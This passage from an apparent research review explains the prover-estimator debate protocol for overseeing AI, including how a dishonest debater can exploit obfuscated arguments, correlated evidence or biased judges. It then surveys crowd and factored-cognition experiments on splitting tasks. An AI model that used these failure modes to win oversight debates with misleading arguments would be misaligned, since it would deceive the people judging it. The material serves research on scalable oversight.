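4. A computer draws answers to the subclaims at random from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the claim. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's gains and losses are the reverse of hers.
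5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate goes back to step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At a leaf, a human judges the claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw.

Suppose Bob gave a claim a probability of 80%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 50%. If Alice said 80% was too high, she gains 0.3 times the stake on average. The stakes increase by a fixed factor ρ at every level. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the stakes are 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 for the splits and 1 for the leaf. Alice also receives an opening payment of 1/256 if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

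Bob can defeat the flawed argument of 100 steps without knowing where the flaw is. He gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%, and adds that exactly one step is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them. If she says at the leaf that 99% was too low, she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false, so her average gain is zero.

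If Alice did know, she could always pick a true step and collect 0.01. A reader raised this case in the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a forum post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025). Irving replied that the two debaters must be similar and that Bob needs access to Alice's thoughts or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, the protocol offers no protection.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first applies when Alice is honest, knows the answers to all her subclaims, and has a stable argument, roughly one that small errors in the subclaims can't overturn. She then earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the depth, however clever Bob is. With ρ = 4 and three splits, this is the opening payment of 1/256. Bob could avoid paying it by denying her true claim. But to stay consistent, he would have to be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, then by at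 least 1/16 about something below it, and by 1/64 at the leaf, where the stake is 1. If he gives up the lie earlier, he also loses at least 1/64 for being inconsistent, four times what he saved.

The second guarantee limits what a dishonest Alice can earn. For any strategy of hers, Bob has a strategy that needs only moderately more computation and limits her average reward to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by telling the truth. This holds only on average across questions. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and training would have to find a good Bob in some other way. The bound on his computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so each split must have few subclaims.

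### What the stability assumption rules out

A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε when each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. This bound must hold even if the errors coincide in the most damaging way.

An argument from many studies can meet this condition with a small ρ. Suppose that 66 of 99 studies find a drug effective, and Alice claims that a majority do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case, where errors always occur in groups of 17, the conclusion has about a 4% chance of changing, so ρ is about 4.

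If only 50 of the 99 studies find the drug effective, changing any one of those 50 results can overturn the majority, and ρ rises to 50. For a proof of 100 steps that must all be true, ρ is 100, and doubts of 1% about each step can add up to certainty that the conclusion is false. If Alice presents such a proof and every step is true, Bob can still assign the conclusion a probability of zero and each step 99%. He loses 0.01 at the leaf, but if the protocol uses ρ = 4 and a single split, he avoids losing 1/16 at the opening. He therefore gains by lying, and the protocol rejects the sound proof along with the flawed one.

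Setting ρ to 100 would allow the sound proof to be accepted, but the guaranteed reward for telling the truth would then be only 1/10,000. Repeatedly halving the proof does not help either. A claim that both halves are right has a ρ of 2, but a proof of 100 steps needs seven levels of halving, and these factors multiply to 2⁷, or 128.

In the discussion of the forum post, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She read the stability condition in the first version as excluding any argument in which errors can accumulate. Her original concern was how to accept good arguments while rejecting bad ones that look the same, and rejecting both does not achieve this. Jacob Pfau, another participant, suggested that the result should matter more to most people because it limits the problem to usefulness and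 leaves safety intact.

Their disagreement depends largely on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody knows. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among the assumptions that a case for an AI system's safety would need.

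For the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving also proved that enough independent evidence for the claims at the leaves makes a stable argument possible. Their construction uses majority votes, as von Neumann's did, and depends on the evidence being independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post from 2026, applies the problem of correlated voters to this construction. Alice chooses the evidence, so she may have picked pieces that all miss the same error, and checking them one at a time would not reveal this.

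### How the cost grows with depth

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates ρ for the split, and Alice loses at once if ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most to the conclusion, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the example with 66 of 99 studies, if the claimed majority is false, Alice has misreported at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking a false one.

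Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee applies to every individual question. But Bob must pick a false subclaim at every level, so his chance of catching a lie in one debate may be as low as 1/ρᵈ. The table gives the average number of debates needed to catch a lie once in this worst case, with 99 subclaims in every split.

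| Depth | 66 of 99 support each claim (ρ about 4) | 50 of 99 support each claim (ρ = 50) | Leaves in the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 99 |
| 2 | 16 | 2,500 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 64 | 125,000 | 970,299 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 16 billion | 941 billion |

With stability, the work of checking grows much more slowly, but still exponentially with depth. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for judgments. The number of questions must grow in proportion to ρᵈ. But the depth of a tree usually grows only with the logarithm of its size, so checking a stable argument can take far less work than checking the whole tree.

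Small errors in probability can grow in the same way. In the worst case, where errors coincide as harmfully as possible, an error of ε in the probabilities at the leaves can become ρε one level up and ρᵈε at the root, d levels up. With ρ = 4 and six levels, errors of 0.01 percentage points could shift the root probability by 41 points. If the 66 favourable studies were instead each wrong independently 1% of the time, 17 of them would almost never be wrong together, and the vote would remove nearly all of the error.

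Human judges may be a source of such coinciding errors, since the proofs treat their judgments as correct. If the judges share a bias that makes them wrong on 2% of leaves, then with ρ = 4 the bound passes 100% after three levels and guarantees nothing. When a reader asked about biased judges, Irving replied that he sees debate as a faster way to evaluate a large computation built from human judgments, so biased judgments can make the result unsafe even if the debate works perfectly.

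Depth also makes training more demanding. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice will answer at least 95% of questions correctly if nearly all questions have stable arguments and training gets close enough to the best strategies. With ρ = 4 and six levels, this guarantee requires that no more than about one question in 1.6 million lack a stable argument, and that training come similarly close to the best possible rewards.

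In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play prover and estimator on questions about long texts. Neither role clearly improved. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way models learn. This explanation is hard to establish with such small models, especially since they trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts instead of using the protocol's payoffs. They do not think the result refutes the theory, and their short debates did not test obfuscated arguments.

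## Crowd experiments that compare split work with whole work

The calculations about noise and voting take the error rate of each step as given, so they can't show whether to split a task. Smaller steps may be easier to get right, but having more of them creates more chances for error. From 2010 onwards, researchers used paid crowds to test which effect is larger, mostly on everyday work such as adding up receipts and editing text.

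### The same people doing both

*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) gave each of 110 online workers one of three tasks to do both whole and in pieces. In the whole version of the arithmetic task, workers saw a ten-item receipt and entered the total. In the split version, they saw one line at a time and added its price to a running total. For sorting, workers ordered seven lines of numbers by how many odd numbers each contained, dragging the lines into place in the whole version and comparing two at a time in the split version. For transcription, they typed out 30 seconds of an audiobook, in one piece or in five parts cut at natural pauses.

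Workers made fewer errors with the split versions of all three tasks. For arithmetic, Cheng and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the chance of a wrong total at about 10% for whole receipts and 5% for split ones. That estimate is rough, and the combined result for all three tasks is clearer. Splitting also made the work slower, though not significantly for transcription, probably because people pause a recording anyway. For arithmetic, the paper's text reports about 42 extra seconds, but its model implies about 19. On average, 77% of workers preferred the split version. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the extra steps helped because workers put some of their thinking on the screen, for example by typing each running total instead of remembering it.

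If the additions failed independently, a 5% error rate over ten additions means each one went wrong about 0.5% of the time. At that rate, workers would get the total of a 100-item receipt wrong about 40% of the time. Splitting seems to have made each addition more accurate, but a mistake in the running total still carries through to the final sum.

In this experiment one person did all the pieces, so nothing could get lost between workers. Cheng and colleagues also designed the splits themselves, for tasks that divide cleanly, and they note that many complex tasks have no such obvious structure.

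### One author or dozens

CrowdForge, a system that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in 2011, passed work between strangers in three kinds of step. In a partition step, a worker divides the task. In a map step, workers process the parts separately, and in a reduce step, someone merges their results. For an encyclopedia article about New York City, one worker outlined the section headings. Several workers then supplied one fact each for a heading, and another worker turned those facts into a paragraph. The computer simply placed the paragraphs one after the other.

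The crowd produced five articles this way, with an average of 36 jobs and a cost of $3.26 per article. Eight other workers each wrote a whole article alone for $3.05. Fifteen raters scored each article from one to five on its use of facts, its language, its structure and how much they liked it. The crowd's articles averaged 4.01, the single authors' articles averaged 3.75, and the Simple English Wikipedia entry got 3.95. The crowd's articles also varied less in quality, and fewer of them were poor.

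With only thirteen articles, this difference is at the edge of statistical significance. The raters also gave impressions without checking the facts, so a smoothly written article with wrong dates could have scored well. And a worker paid three dollars to research and write an entire article may do it badly for lack of motivation, even if the task is not too hard. CrowdForge's designers saw an extreme case of this when they asked for a table comparing family cars. A crowd completed it in 54 jobs for $3.70, but no single worker produced a similar table, even when offered more than the whole crowd had received.

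The comparison is fairer to the single worker when participants have professional skills. *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming* (Aghayi and LaToza, 2022) tested 28 programmers, who built part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with ordinary tools, and half worked in crowds of seven on small jobs, such as adding one behaviour to one function. Newcomers to the crowds made their first contribution after 44 minutes, compared with 164 minutes for those working alone. A crowd of seven worked 5.76 times as fast as one person, so each member got somewhat less done than a programmer working alone. Reviewers who did not know how the programmers had worked found no significant difference in code quality.

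That result favors splitting, but the experiment had only two crowds of seven people and could easily have missed a real difference in quality. Aghayi and LaToza also left out the effort of designing the program so that it could be split, and a bad split would happen at that stage.

In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025) followed CrowdForge's approach in a more routine job. Paid laypeople labelled sentences from app reviews by the quality they concerned, such as security or stability. Some chose among all the categories at once, while others did two smaller jobs in sequence. Splitting seemed to help, but many mistakes remained. The crowd's average accuracy was 63% in one phase and 72% in the next.

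### When the split itself is wrong

One of the five New York articles had a bad outline, written by a single worker, and its problems spread through the roughly 35 later jobs that depended on it. A wrong fact does much less damage. The outlines had about five headings each, so if one worker wrote each paragraph, about 30 jobs were left for collecting facts, or five to six per heading. Whoever wrote the paragraph could leave out a fact that looked wrong, but could not change the headings.

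CrowdForge's designers then tested merging several workers' outlines as a remedy. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Another twenty each combined three of these outlines into a new one without adding anything of their own. Raters who compared merged outlines with originals preferred the merged one 61% of the time. Merging also got rid of the worst outlines. Seven of the originals won 35% or less of their comparisons, while no merged outline fell below 35%.

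The designers concluded that merging can work better than a vote, but they did not run a vote. If raters always agreed on which of two outlines was better, the best of three would beat a randomly chosen fourth 75% of the time. Real raters disagree, so the figure would be lower, but a vote might still have done as well as merging. The test does support having several people attempt the split, since a second attempt at the outline takes only one more job and a bad outline can spoil 35.

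CrowdForge's designers decided in advance that there would be headings, facts and paragraphs. Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann presented in 2012, let the crowd decide how to divide the whole task. Workers first judged whether a task was small enough for the price on offer. They solved it if it was and divided it if it wasn't, and each subtask went through the same procedure. Other workers merged the solutions, and votes decided between competing versions.

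Without supervision, Turkomatic's crowds had only partial success. The results improved substantially when the people who requested the work could watch the tree grow and edit it. This fits the worry that people who each see only one node can't find the good splits that factored cognition depends on. But requesters could also replace bad solutions, so the improvement doesn't show how much of the trouble came from the splits.

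Splitting a task can also keep important information from every worker. CrowdForge tried to have a crowd write a newspaper story about a scientific paper on the popularity of songs. Workers who received the whole paper struggled to pick out its main point, so CrowdForge gave workers shorter pieces, such as the abstract. The best openings impressed a professional journalist. But none of the 16 openings or 8 descriptions of the research mentioned the important finding that it is very hard to predict which songs will become popular, so voting among these texts could not have recovered it. The short pieces may not have caused the omission, however, since the scientific paper's first author said that many professional reporters had missed the same point.

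### Finding, fixing and checking

The experiments with whole articles reveal little about the stage at which errors survive. That stage is easier to see in Soylent's Find-Fix-Verify method, in which separate groups of workers mark problems, correct them and vote on the corrections. In *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) estimated that about 30% of what crowd workers produce on open-ended tasks is poor. When they asked workers to correct an error-filled paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men*, one corrected a single misspelt word and stopped. Others added mistakes, such as shortening the title to *Of Mice* or calling the book a movie.

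Find-Fix-Verify separates finding from fixing because a worker who does both tends to choose the easiest mistake, whereas a worker who is given a marked passage has to deal with it. Soylent sent a passage on to be fixed if at least a fifth of the finders had marked it, and workers who had corrected a passage could not vote on its corrections.

Bernstein and colleagues tested the method on five texts with 49 errors. The finders marked 33 of the errors, and the crowd corrected 29. Of the 20 errors that remained, the finders had missed 16. Each of the other four was in a passage with another error, and the workers fixed only the more noticeable one. In the later stages, the crowd chose a successful correction for 29 of the 33 marked errors, even though 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical.

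Checking was less effective when Soylent's workers shortened text. They proposed 126 rewrites, of which 37 were ungrammatical. Voters rejected 19 of these, but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, so the share of ungrammatical rewrites fell only from 29% to 20%. The voters misjudged grammar in 33 cases, only four fewer than if they had accepted every rewrite.

The instructions may explain part of this. Each voter had to name at least one rewrite with serious language errors and at least one that changed the meaning, which pushed voters to object even if all the rewrites were good. Some of the grammatical rewrites may also have deserved rejection because they changed the meaning. The two votes also had different goals. Proofreading needed only one good correction for each passage. For shortening, Soylent kept as many versions as possible so that the user could choose a length, and any bad version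 that passed could end up in the text.

Some errors appeared only when Soylent combined the edits. In a technical text, one worker cut a remark in parentheses and another cut the main phrase. Neither could know what the other was cutting, and the two cuts didn't match. In a commentary on Soylent, Kittur (2015), one of CrowdForge's designers, called this an important limitation. Quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related places.

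Bernstein and colleagues compared Soylent with Microsoft Word's grammar checker, which found 15 of the 49 errors. They did not compare it with workers who each edited a whole text for similar pay, so their counts show where errors survive in a split task but not whether a single editor would have missed more.

### Building on a stranger's guess

In a chain, each worker can improve on earlier work but is also exposed to its mistakes. *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes* (Little, Chilton and colleagues, 2010) compared chains with groups of people who each worked alone on the same task.

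Little and colleagues had six workers in a chain take turns describing each of 30 pictures. Each worker saw the best version so far, and after each new attempt, voters decided which version to keep. In the parallel condition, six workers each started from scratch and voters picked the best result. Raters gave the chains' descriptions an average of 7.9 out of 10 and the parallel descriptions 7.4. The chains' descriptions were also longer, at 336 characters against 241, and raters generally preferred longer descriptions. Once the researchers allowed for length, the difference in ratings disappeared. The same could be true of CrowdForge's articles, which were 67% longer than those by single authors.

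When inventing company names, workers who saw earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average than those who worked alone, with ratings of 6.4 and 6.2. But for four of the six companies, the best name came from someone working alone. In one chain of workers, the first five names all contained the word "chat", and the next two workers used it in all of theirs.

The third task was to read text that Little and colleagues had blurred until some words were illegible on their own. Sixteen workers tried each of twelve passages. In the chains, each worker saw the latest guess for every word. The chains got 65% of the words right and the parallel groups 62%, not a significant difference. One chain, however, got only 30% right. Its passage was a warning not to touch anything in a house full of old and expensive things. By the eighth worker, the chain had turned it into a friendly invitation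 that began "Please do ask", and the sixteenth worker's version was almost the same. Several people working alone deciphered the same passage almost perfectly.

Later workers inherited the wrong words and probably made new mistakes while looking for words to fit them, which would compound the errors. The friendly version made some sense, so they had little reason to start again. A worker on another passage complained that "it's hard to see anything else but the words already there".

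Majority voting gave little protection against this. For each word, the computer chose the most common guess among the sixteen, and anyone who left an earlier guess unchanged counted as voting for it. One early mistake could therefore collect many votes that were far from independent. In the picture task, voters compared versions before the next worker saw anything, so they could stop a bad one. Little and colleagues suggest running several chains side by side and continuing only the best.

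### Which errors the experiments could reveal

These experiments measured different things, so their results can't be combined into one verdict on splitting. Cheng and colleagues knew every right answer and could count wrong answers in the smallest subtasks, but their design excluded bad splits and hand-offs between workers. CrowdForge's raters saw only finished articles, so their scores don't distinguish a bad outline from wrong facts or a clumsy merge, and they don't reflect errors that the raters didn't notice. The counts from Soylent separate missed errors from failed corrections and bad votes. For the blurred passages, Little and colleagues had the original text and every intermediate version, so their results show errors persisting along a chain. None of these experiments traced single errors through a long workflow with different kinds of steps, which Li and colleagues later did with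 the bomb plot.

The trees were also shallow. A CrowdForge article has two splits, one into sections and one into facts, and a person merges each fact only once. The longest chain in Little and colleagues' experiments had sixteen steps, and its average accuracy rose for about eight steps and then levelled off. That is encouraging, but all sixteen workers attempted the same small puzzle, and nobody had to combine their results into a larger answer.

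Deeper trees would need people to merge the results of other merges, and the 30% rate of poor work is a bad sign for that. It is well above one in six, the error rate at which von Neumann's majority votes stop working. The comparison is loose, since a clumsy paragraph differs from a flipped bit and a computer can count votes without error. But if crowd workers wrote 30% of merges badly and each merge depended on the one before, only about a third of results would come through three merges undamaged, unless someone repaired them between merges.

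## Crowd experiments on lost context and inherited errors

When a task is split into a deep tree of subtasks and workers are unreliable, some workers need to correct the errors they receive. Li and colleagues tested how far crowds do this by running the steps of the bomb plot task with both correct and flawed input. They kept every intermediate result, so they could trace a mistake from the step where it entered to the final report.

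Their pipeline came from *CrowdIA* (Li, Luther and North, 2018), which began with individuals solving mysteries in five fixed steps. Everyone who received the hardest mystery had to go back and revise earlier steps after finishing. When the steps were split among strangers, workers struggled most with the diagrams that earlier workers had drawn to organise the evidence. The final system therefore had workers attach ready-made tags to facts, and it divided each step's input into context slices. Crowds, who unlike the individuals could not revise earlier steps, solved two easier mysteries this way but failed on the hardest, the bomb plot.

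### Five steps with good and bad input

To find out what goes wrong, Li and colleagues hired 325 workers on Mechanical Turk. All of them knew the weapon, the names of four terrorists and the time of the attack, 9 a.m. on 30 April 2003. The steps were as follows:

1. Three workers rate each document's relevance from 0 to 100. It goes forward if at least two of them rate it above 50.
2. One worker extracts the important facts as simple sentences, and a second corrects and completes them.
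3. Three workers tag each fact with any possible target it mentions and with the known facts it relates to. The computer then collects the facts about each location in a profile.
4. Three workers judge which location is the likeliest target.
5. One worker writes up the case for the winning location, and another reviews it.

In one condition, every step received correct input, which the researchers had prepared from the exercise's answer sheet. In the other three, each step received the previous crowd's output, and workers saw one item, three items or all of them, depending on the condition. The items were documents in the first two steps, facts in the third and profiles in the fourth.

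### How the target disappeared

With one document per worker, the crowd passed along seven of the ten relevant documents and two of the five irrelevant ones. The three relevant documents it dropped included the only one about the New York Stock Exchange. The crowd probably dropped it because the terrorist with access to the exchange serviced vending machines there under a false name.

After that, the pipeline could not reach the right answer, even though the later workers did nothing wrong. The workers in step 2 had no facts about the exchange to extract, so step 3 produced no profile of it and nobody in step 4 could choose it. The step 4 workers picked an apartment in Queens that two of the terrorists had rented under aliases, and "the USA" came a close second.

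The final account contained one of the six key facts. Writers who received the correct profile of the stock exchange included all six and connected them logically. This comparison shows how much of the failure came from incorrect input. Because the researchers supplied fresh correct input at every step, it doesn't show that a crowd could have solved the whole mystery if it had kept the right document.

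A smaller mistake concerned Cedric Whappadder, the terrorist who owned the carpet shop with the explosives. A customer phoned to say that he would pick up a carpet, but a worker in step 2 wrote that Whappadder would pick it up. The final account repeated the mistake (an inherited error) and combined it with correct facts into a false story (a compounding error). Li and colleagues had four more pairs of workers write the account from the same profile. Three pairs repeated the mistake, and the fourth submitted only "all terrorist attack attempt in April month".

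Workers also extracted facts from the two irrelevant documents, which Li and colleagues count as compounding errors. Later workers accidentally corrected some of these errors. Workers in step 4 rated the locations from irrelevant documents as unlikely targets, and the writer in step 5 left out two irrelevant facts.

These fixes all removed something unnecessary. Workers could sometimes infer missing information, as when they guessed that the "carpet" was really explosives and that the target was near the shop. But they could not work out that the stock exchange was involved from facts that never mentioned it. Because each step condensed what it received, later workers could delete a false lead far more easily than they could recover lost information.

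Bad input did not always lead to worse work. In step 2, workers who received the crowd's selection of documents extracted more correct facts than workers who received all ten relevant ones. Li and colleagues suspected that many had stopped at the minimum, so they repeated the step with 38 new workers and required at least two facts per document. Most extracted exactly two, and the quality did not improve. Crowds found only about half of the 19 important facts in this step, so small differences between conditions don't mean much.

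### Careless workers and trusting ones

Li and colleagues sort the mistakes that workers introduced themselves into five kinds:

- *Insufficient context*: accepting an irrelevant document because nothing in it proved that it was irrelevant.
- *Misinterpretation*: listing "Sudan and Afghanistan", where a terrorist had trained, as a possible target.
- *Inattention to background knowledge*: proposing the carpet shop's basement as the target, although the explosives were there only until 26 April.
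- *Failing the task goals*: rejecting a document about how the terrorists may have funded the attack because it did not reveal the location.
- *Low effort*: typing "goode" as an explanation.

Only insufficient context results directly from splitting the task, but the kinds of error are hard to tell apart in practice. In step 3, meaningless explanations became more common when the facts came from other workers, mostly for facts about aliases and phone numbers that made little sense alone. Li and colleagues suggest that poor input confused people about what they were supposed to do. Some apparent laziness may therefore have been another effect of lost context.

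Workers knew that strangers had produced their input, yet most accepted it as correct. Li and colleagues call this "inaccuracy blindness", after earlier research on teams whose members assumed that a partner's work was sound. Expert analysts usually go back to the raw material before they rely on someone else's analysis, but the crowd had little chance to do so. From step 3 onwards, the pipeline gave workers extracted facts or profiles instead of the documents, so someone who doubted the sentence about the carpet couldn't look it up. The experiment therefore can't show whether workers accepted errors because they trusted their input too much or because they couldn't check it.

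Some workers recognised poor input and explained what was missing. Li and colleagues propose letting them send such work back to the previous step. A later dissertation, *Solving Mysteries with Crowds* (2020), presents CrowdTrace, a tool that lets a non-expert examine a crowd's whole analysis, identify the important problems and create microtasks to fix them.

### One document, three or fifteen

If missing context causes errors, an obvious remedy is to show each worker more context. The table compares the three conditions in which crowds worked from earlier crowds' output.

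| | One item per worker | Three items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents passed on in step 1 (of 10) | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Irrelevant documents passed on in step 1 (of 5) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Low-effort explanations in step 1 (of 45) | 1 | 7 | 30 |
| Facts extracted in step 2 | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Relevant documents ignored in step 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Location chosen in step 4 | Apartment in Queens | New York State | Springfield, Virginia |
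| Key facts in the final account (of 6) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Li and colleagues give two different counts of irrelevant documents for the three-item condition, one and three. The correct count must be three, because 12 documents went on to step 2 and nine of them were relevant.

When workers got larger slices, they kept the document about the stock exchange in step 1. They could use one document to interpret another, but they also saw connections that weren't there. One worker linked a terrorist's phone call from the Netherlands to Dutch passports from a different crime.

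The rise from seven to ten relevant documents exaggerates the crowds' improvement, because they also passed more documents overall. Random selections of 9, 12 and 14 documents would contain 6, 8 and 9.3 relevant ones on average, so each crowd did better than chance by only about one document. When everyone saw all fifteen documents, the perfect score may have been due more to leniency than to understanding, since two of the three raters gave a low-effort explanation for every document and two votes were enough to pass one.

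In step 2, neither crowd with larger slices then extracted any facts about the stock exchange, even though both had the relevant document. Workers had to read several thousand words across 14 documents for a fixed payment, and they skipped whole documents. The extra context had prevented one error but allowed another that had the same effect on the answer.

Larger slices helped more in step 4, where workers could compare candidates and rule some out. Nobody who saw three or more profiles gave a low-effort explanation. Li and colleagues therefore recommend several documents for judging relevance, small slices for extracting facts, and large slices for tagging facts and comparing locations. They did not test this combination.

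How documents are grouped matters as well. The slices of three did not overlap, so each document appeared with only two others. Pairing every document with every other once would have required 35 slices instead of five, and seven times as many raters.

These results come from one plot and one pipeline, which ran once per condition except for the repeated steps. Larger slices also meant fewer workers (100 in the one-item condition and 21 in the all-item condition), so a single careless person did more damage. The researchers accepted anyone with an approval rate above 90%, a low bar for such studies. The clues in the training exercise were also deliberately scattered and hidden behind aliases. Lost context probably does less harm in ordinary documents, as the crowds' success with the two easier mysteries suggests.

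### Summaries that go up the tree and back down

Workers can also get an overview of the material without reading all of it. In *Context Trees*, Verroios and Bernstein (2014) had crowds rate the importance of 30 scenes in a film and 29 passages in a detective story. In the story, two police officers disagree about whether a man they left in a burning apartment was already dead. He felt cold to the officer who had just touched a hot wall and warm to the one who had been handling snow. A worker who reads only the passage with the snow can't know that this detail will solve the case.

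Each worker summarised four neighbouring passages of the story. Others voted on these summaries and combined them three at a time, until one summary covered the whole story. New workers then started from this top summary, read down to their own part and rated the importance of each piece within it. The computer scaled their ratings so that no piece could score higher than the branch it belonged to. In a branch with a score of 0.5, for example, ratings of 3, 3 and 6 became 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

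Verroios and Bernstein compared the results with the rankings of four experienced freelancers who knew the whole work. For short lists of the film's most important scenes, context trees were three to four times as accurate as workers who saw only four scenes each. For the story, they were about 50% more accurate. For a list of six scenes, the trees did about as well as workers who had watched the whole film, but worse than workers who had read the whole story. Workers who received only the top summary, without the downward pass, matched the tree on the story but did clearly worse on the film.

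The context tree for the film cost $210, while paying people to watch the whole film cost $80. Verroios and Bernstein estimate that a tree with about four branches per split takes roughly three times as much work as a single pass, however long the material is. The method is therefore useful mainly when the material is too long for one person.

One such task was a puzzle made of 462,400 words. Sequences of related words formed letters and digits, and sequences of these formed a picture of a tennis player. After the upward pass, the racket and torso were largely missing because workers had overlooked some sequences. Other workers then saw the draft picture and rated how much each letter or digit mattered to it, and the missing parts became much clearer. The bomb plot pipeline had no such step. A draft can also mislead people if it suggests the wrong picture.

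Context trees would not have solved the bomb plot's problem with aliases. Verroios and Bernstein asked the person commissioning the work to supply one fixed name for each character, which the editor of the bomb plot could do only after discovering the aliases. A summary can also leave out an important event. The branch containing the event then receives a low score, and the scene can't score higher than its branch, even if the person rating the scene recognises its importance. The experiments do not show how often this happens, because the crowd built only one tree of summaries for each work.

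### Three rounds of merging or seven

The number of times a piece of information is merged depends on the shape of the workflow. *Crowdlines* (Luther, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) studied this with introductory psychology syllabi, each a list of 25 topics. It first asked 153 people to merge two lists by grouping related topics. Workers who saw both lists in full and could work in any order formed groups closer to those of two experts than did workers who judged one pair of topics at a time. They also took less time, and 63% finished, compared with 16% of those who faced up to 625 pairs. Because they had both more context and more freedom to choose an order, it is unclear which helped more.

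Luther and colleagues then had crowds merge eight syllabi in a chain and in a tournament, ten times each. In the chain, each worker added one new syllabus to the result so far, which took seven merges in a row. In the tournament, four workers merged pairs of syllabi, two merged the results, and a seventh made the final list. Both methods used seven workers, but the tournament took 88 minutes on average and the chain took 182.

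The tournament also lost fewer topics. On average, 70% survived each round, compared with 55% in the chain. If these rates applied equally to all topics, about 34% would survive the tournament's three rounds, but only 1.5% of topics from the chain's first two syllabi would survive its seven rounds. Topics from the chain's last syllabus would go through only one round. Real losses were probably less extreme, since a topic that several syllabi share is more likely to be kept. But the tournament's final lists represented the eight syllabi more evenly than the chain's did.

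In a further test, 115 people had 20 minutes to plan a short psychology course. Luther and colleagues scored the plans from 0 to 1 by how well they covered the eight most widely taught topics. People given a tournament outline averaged 0.41, those given a chain outline averaged 0.28, and those given the eight original syllabi averaged 0.35. Merging the syllabi in a chain had therefore not made them more useful.

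### A computer that keeps the overview

The Knowledge Accelerator, which Hahn, Chang and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in 2016, relies on software for the overview of an article. Workers find web pages about a question, such as how to unclog a bathtub drain, and copy out useful passages. They propose categories with a few examples, then a machine-learning program called Alloy sorts most of the passages, and people sort those it can't place. According to Neuroscience News' *Crowd Augmented Cognition*, each job takes five to ten minutes and pays a dollar. The article's structure comes from the collected material, so a single worker's outline can't spoil it the way one did in CrowdForge.

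*Big Thinking in Small Pieces* (Spice, 2016), the university's own account, reports results for 11 questions. Paid reviewers rated the crowd's articles significantly higher than competing web pages, including Google's top five results, except on travel. Each article cost about $100, roughly thirty times as much as one from CrowdForge. The ratings show that people who each see only a part can produce an article that readers find useful. Like the ratings of CrowdForge's articles, they don't measure how many errors the text contained.

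## Factored cognition experiments with people

The crowd experiments were mostly meant to get useful output from paid workers. Ought wanted to test factored cognition, the idea that people can solve hard problems in pieces that are "mostly context-free" (Ought, 2018). Many participants were volunteers who knew the purpose of the research, so carelessness should have been less of a problem than in the bomb plot experiment. That makes it easier to see how much splitting a task harms the results.

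### Ten minutes per programmer

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran Relay, the experiment with chains of programmers that Goldhaber and Evans later described. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require both an insight and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player took over the notes and the code. The chain ended only when someone computed the right answer, which the website could confirm, so the only effect errors could have on the outcome was to keep a chain from finishing.

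The 103 programmers who volunteered worked for 48 hours in total on 40 problems and solved four. Relay therefore took 12 hours of work per solved problem, 8 to 36 times the 20 to 90 minutes that Goldhaber and Evans estimated one of their players would need alone. But most of those hours went into problems that nobody finished, and many chains stopped before they had a fair chance. The average problem received only 72 minutes of work, about what a single person might need, and 15 of the 40 chains had no more than five players.

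Four chains show how much the outcomes varied.

| Problem | Turns | Time at ten minutes per turn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 | 30 minutes | Solved |
| Empty Chairs | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | Unsolved, with significant progress |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 | 2 hours 10 minutes | Answer off by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 | 6 hours 50 minutes | Unsolved, with a bug in one line |

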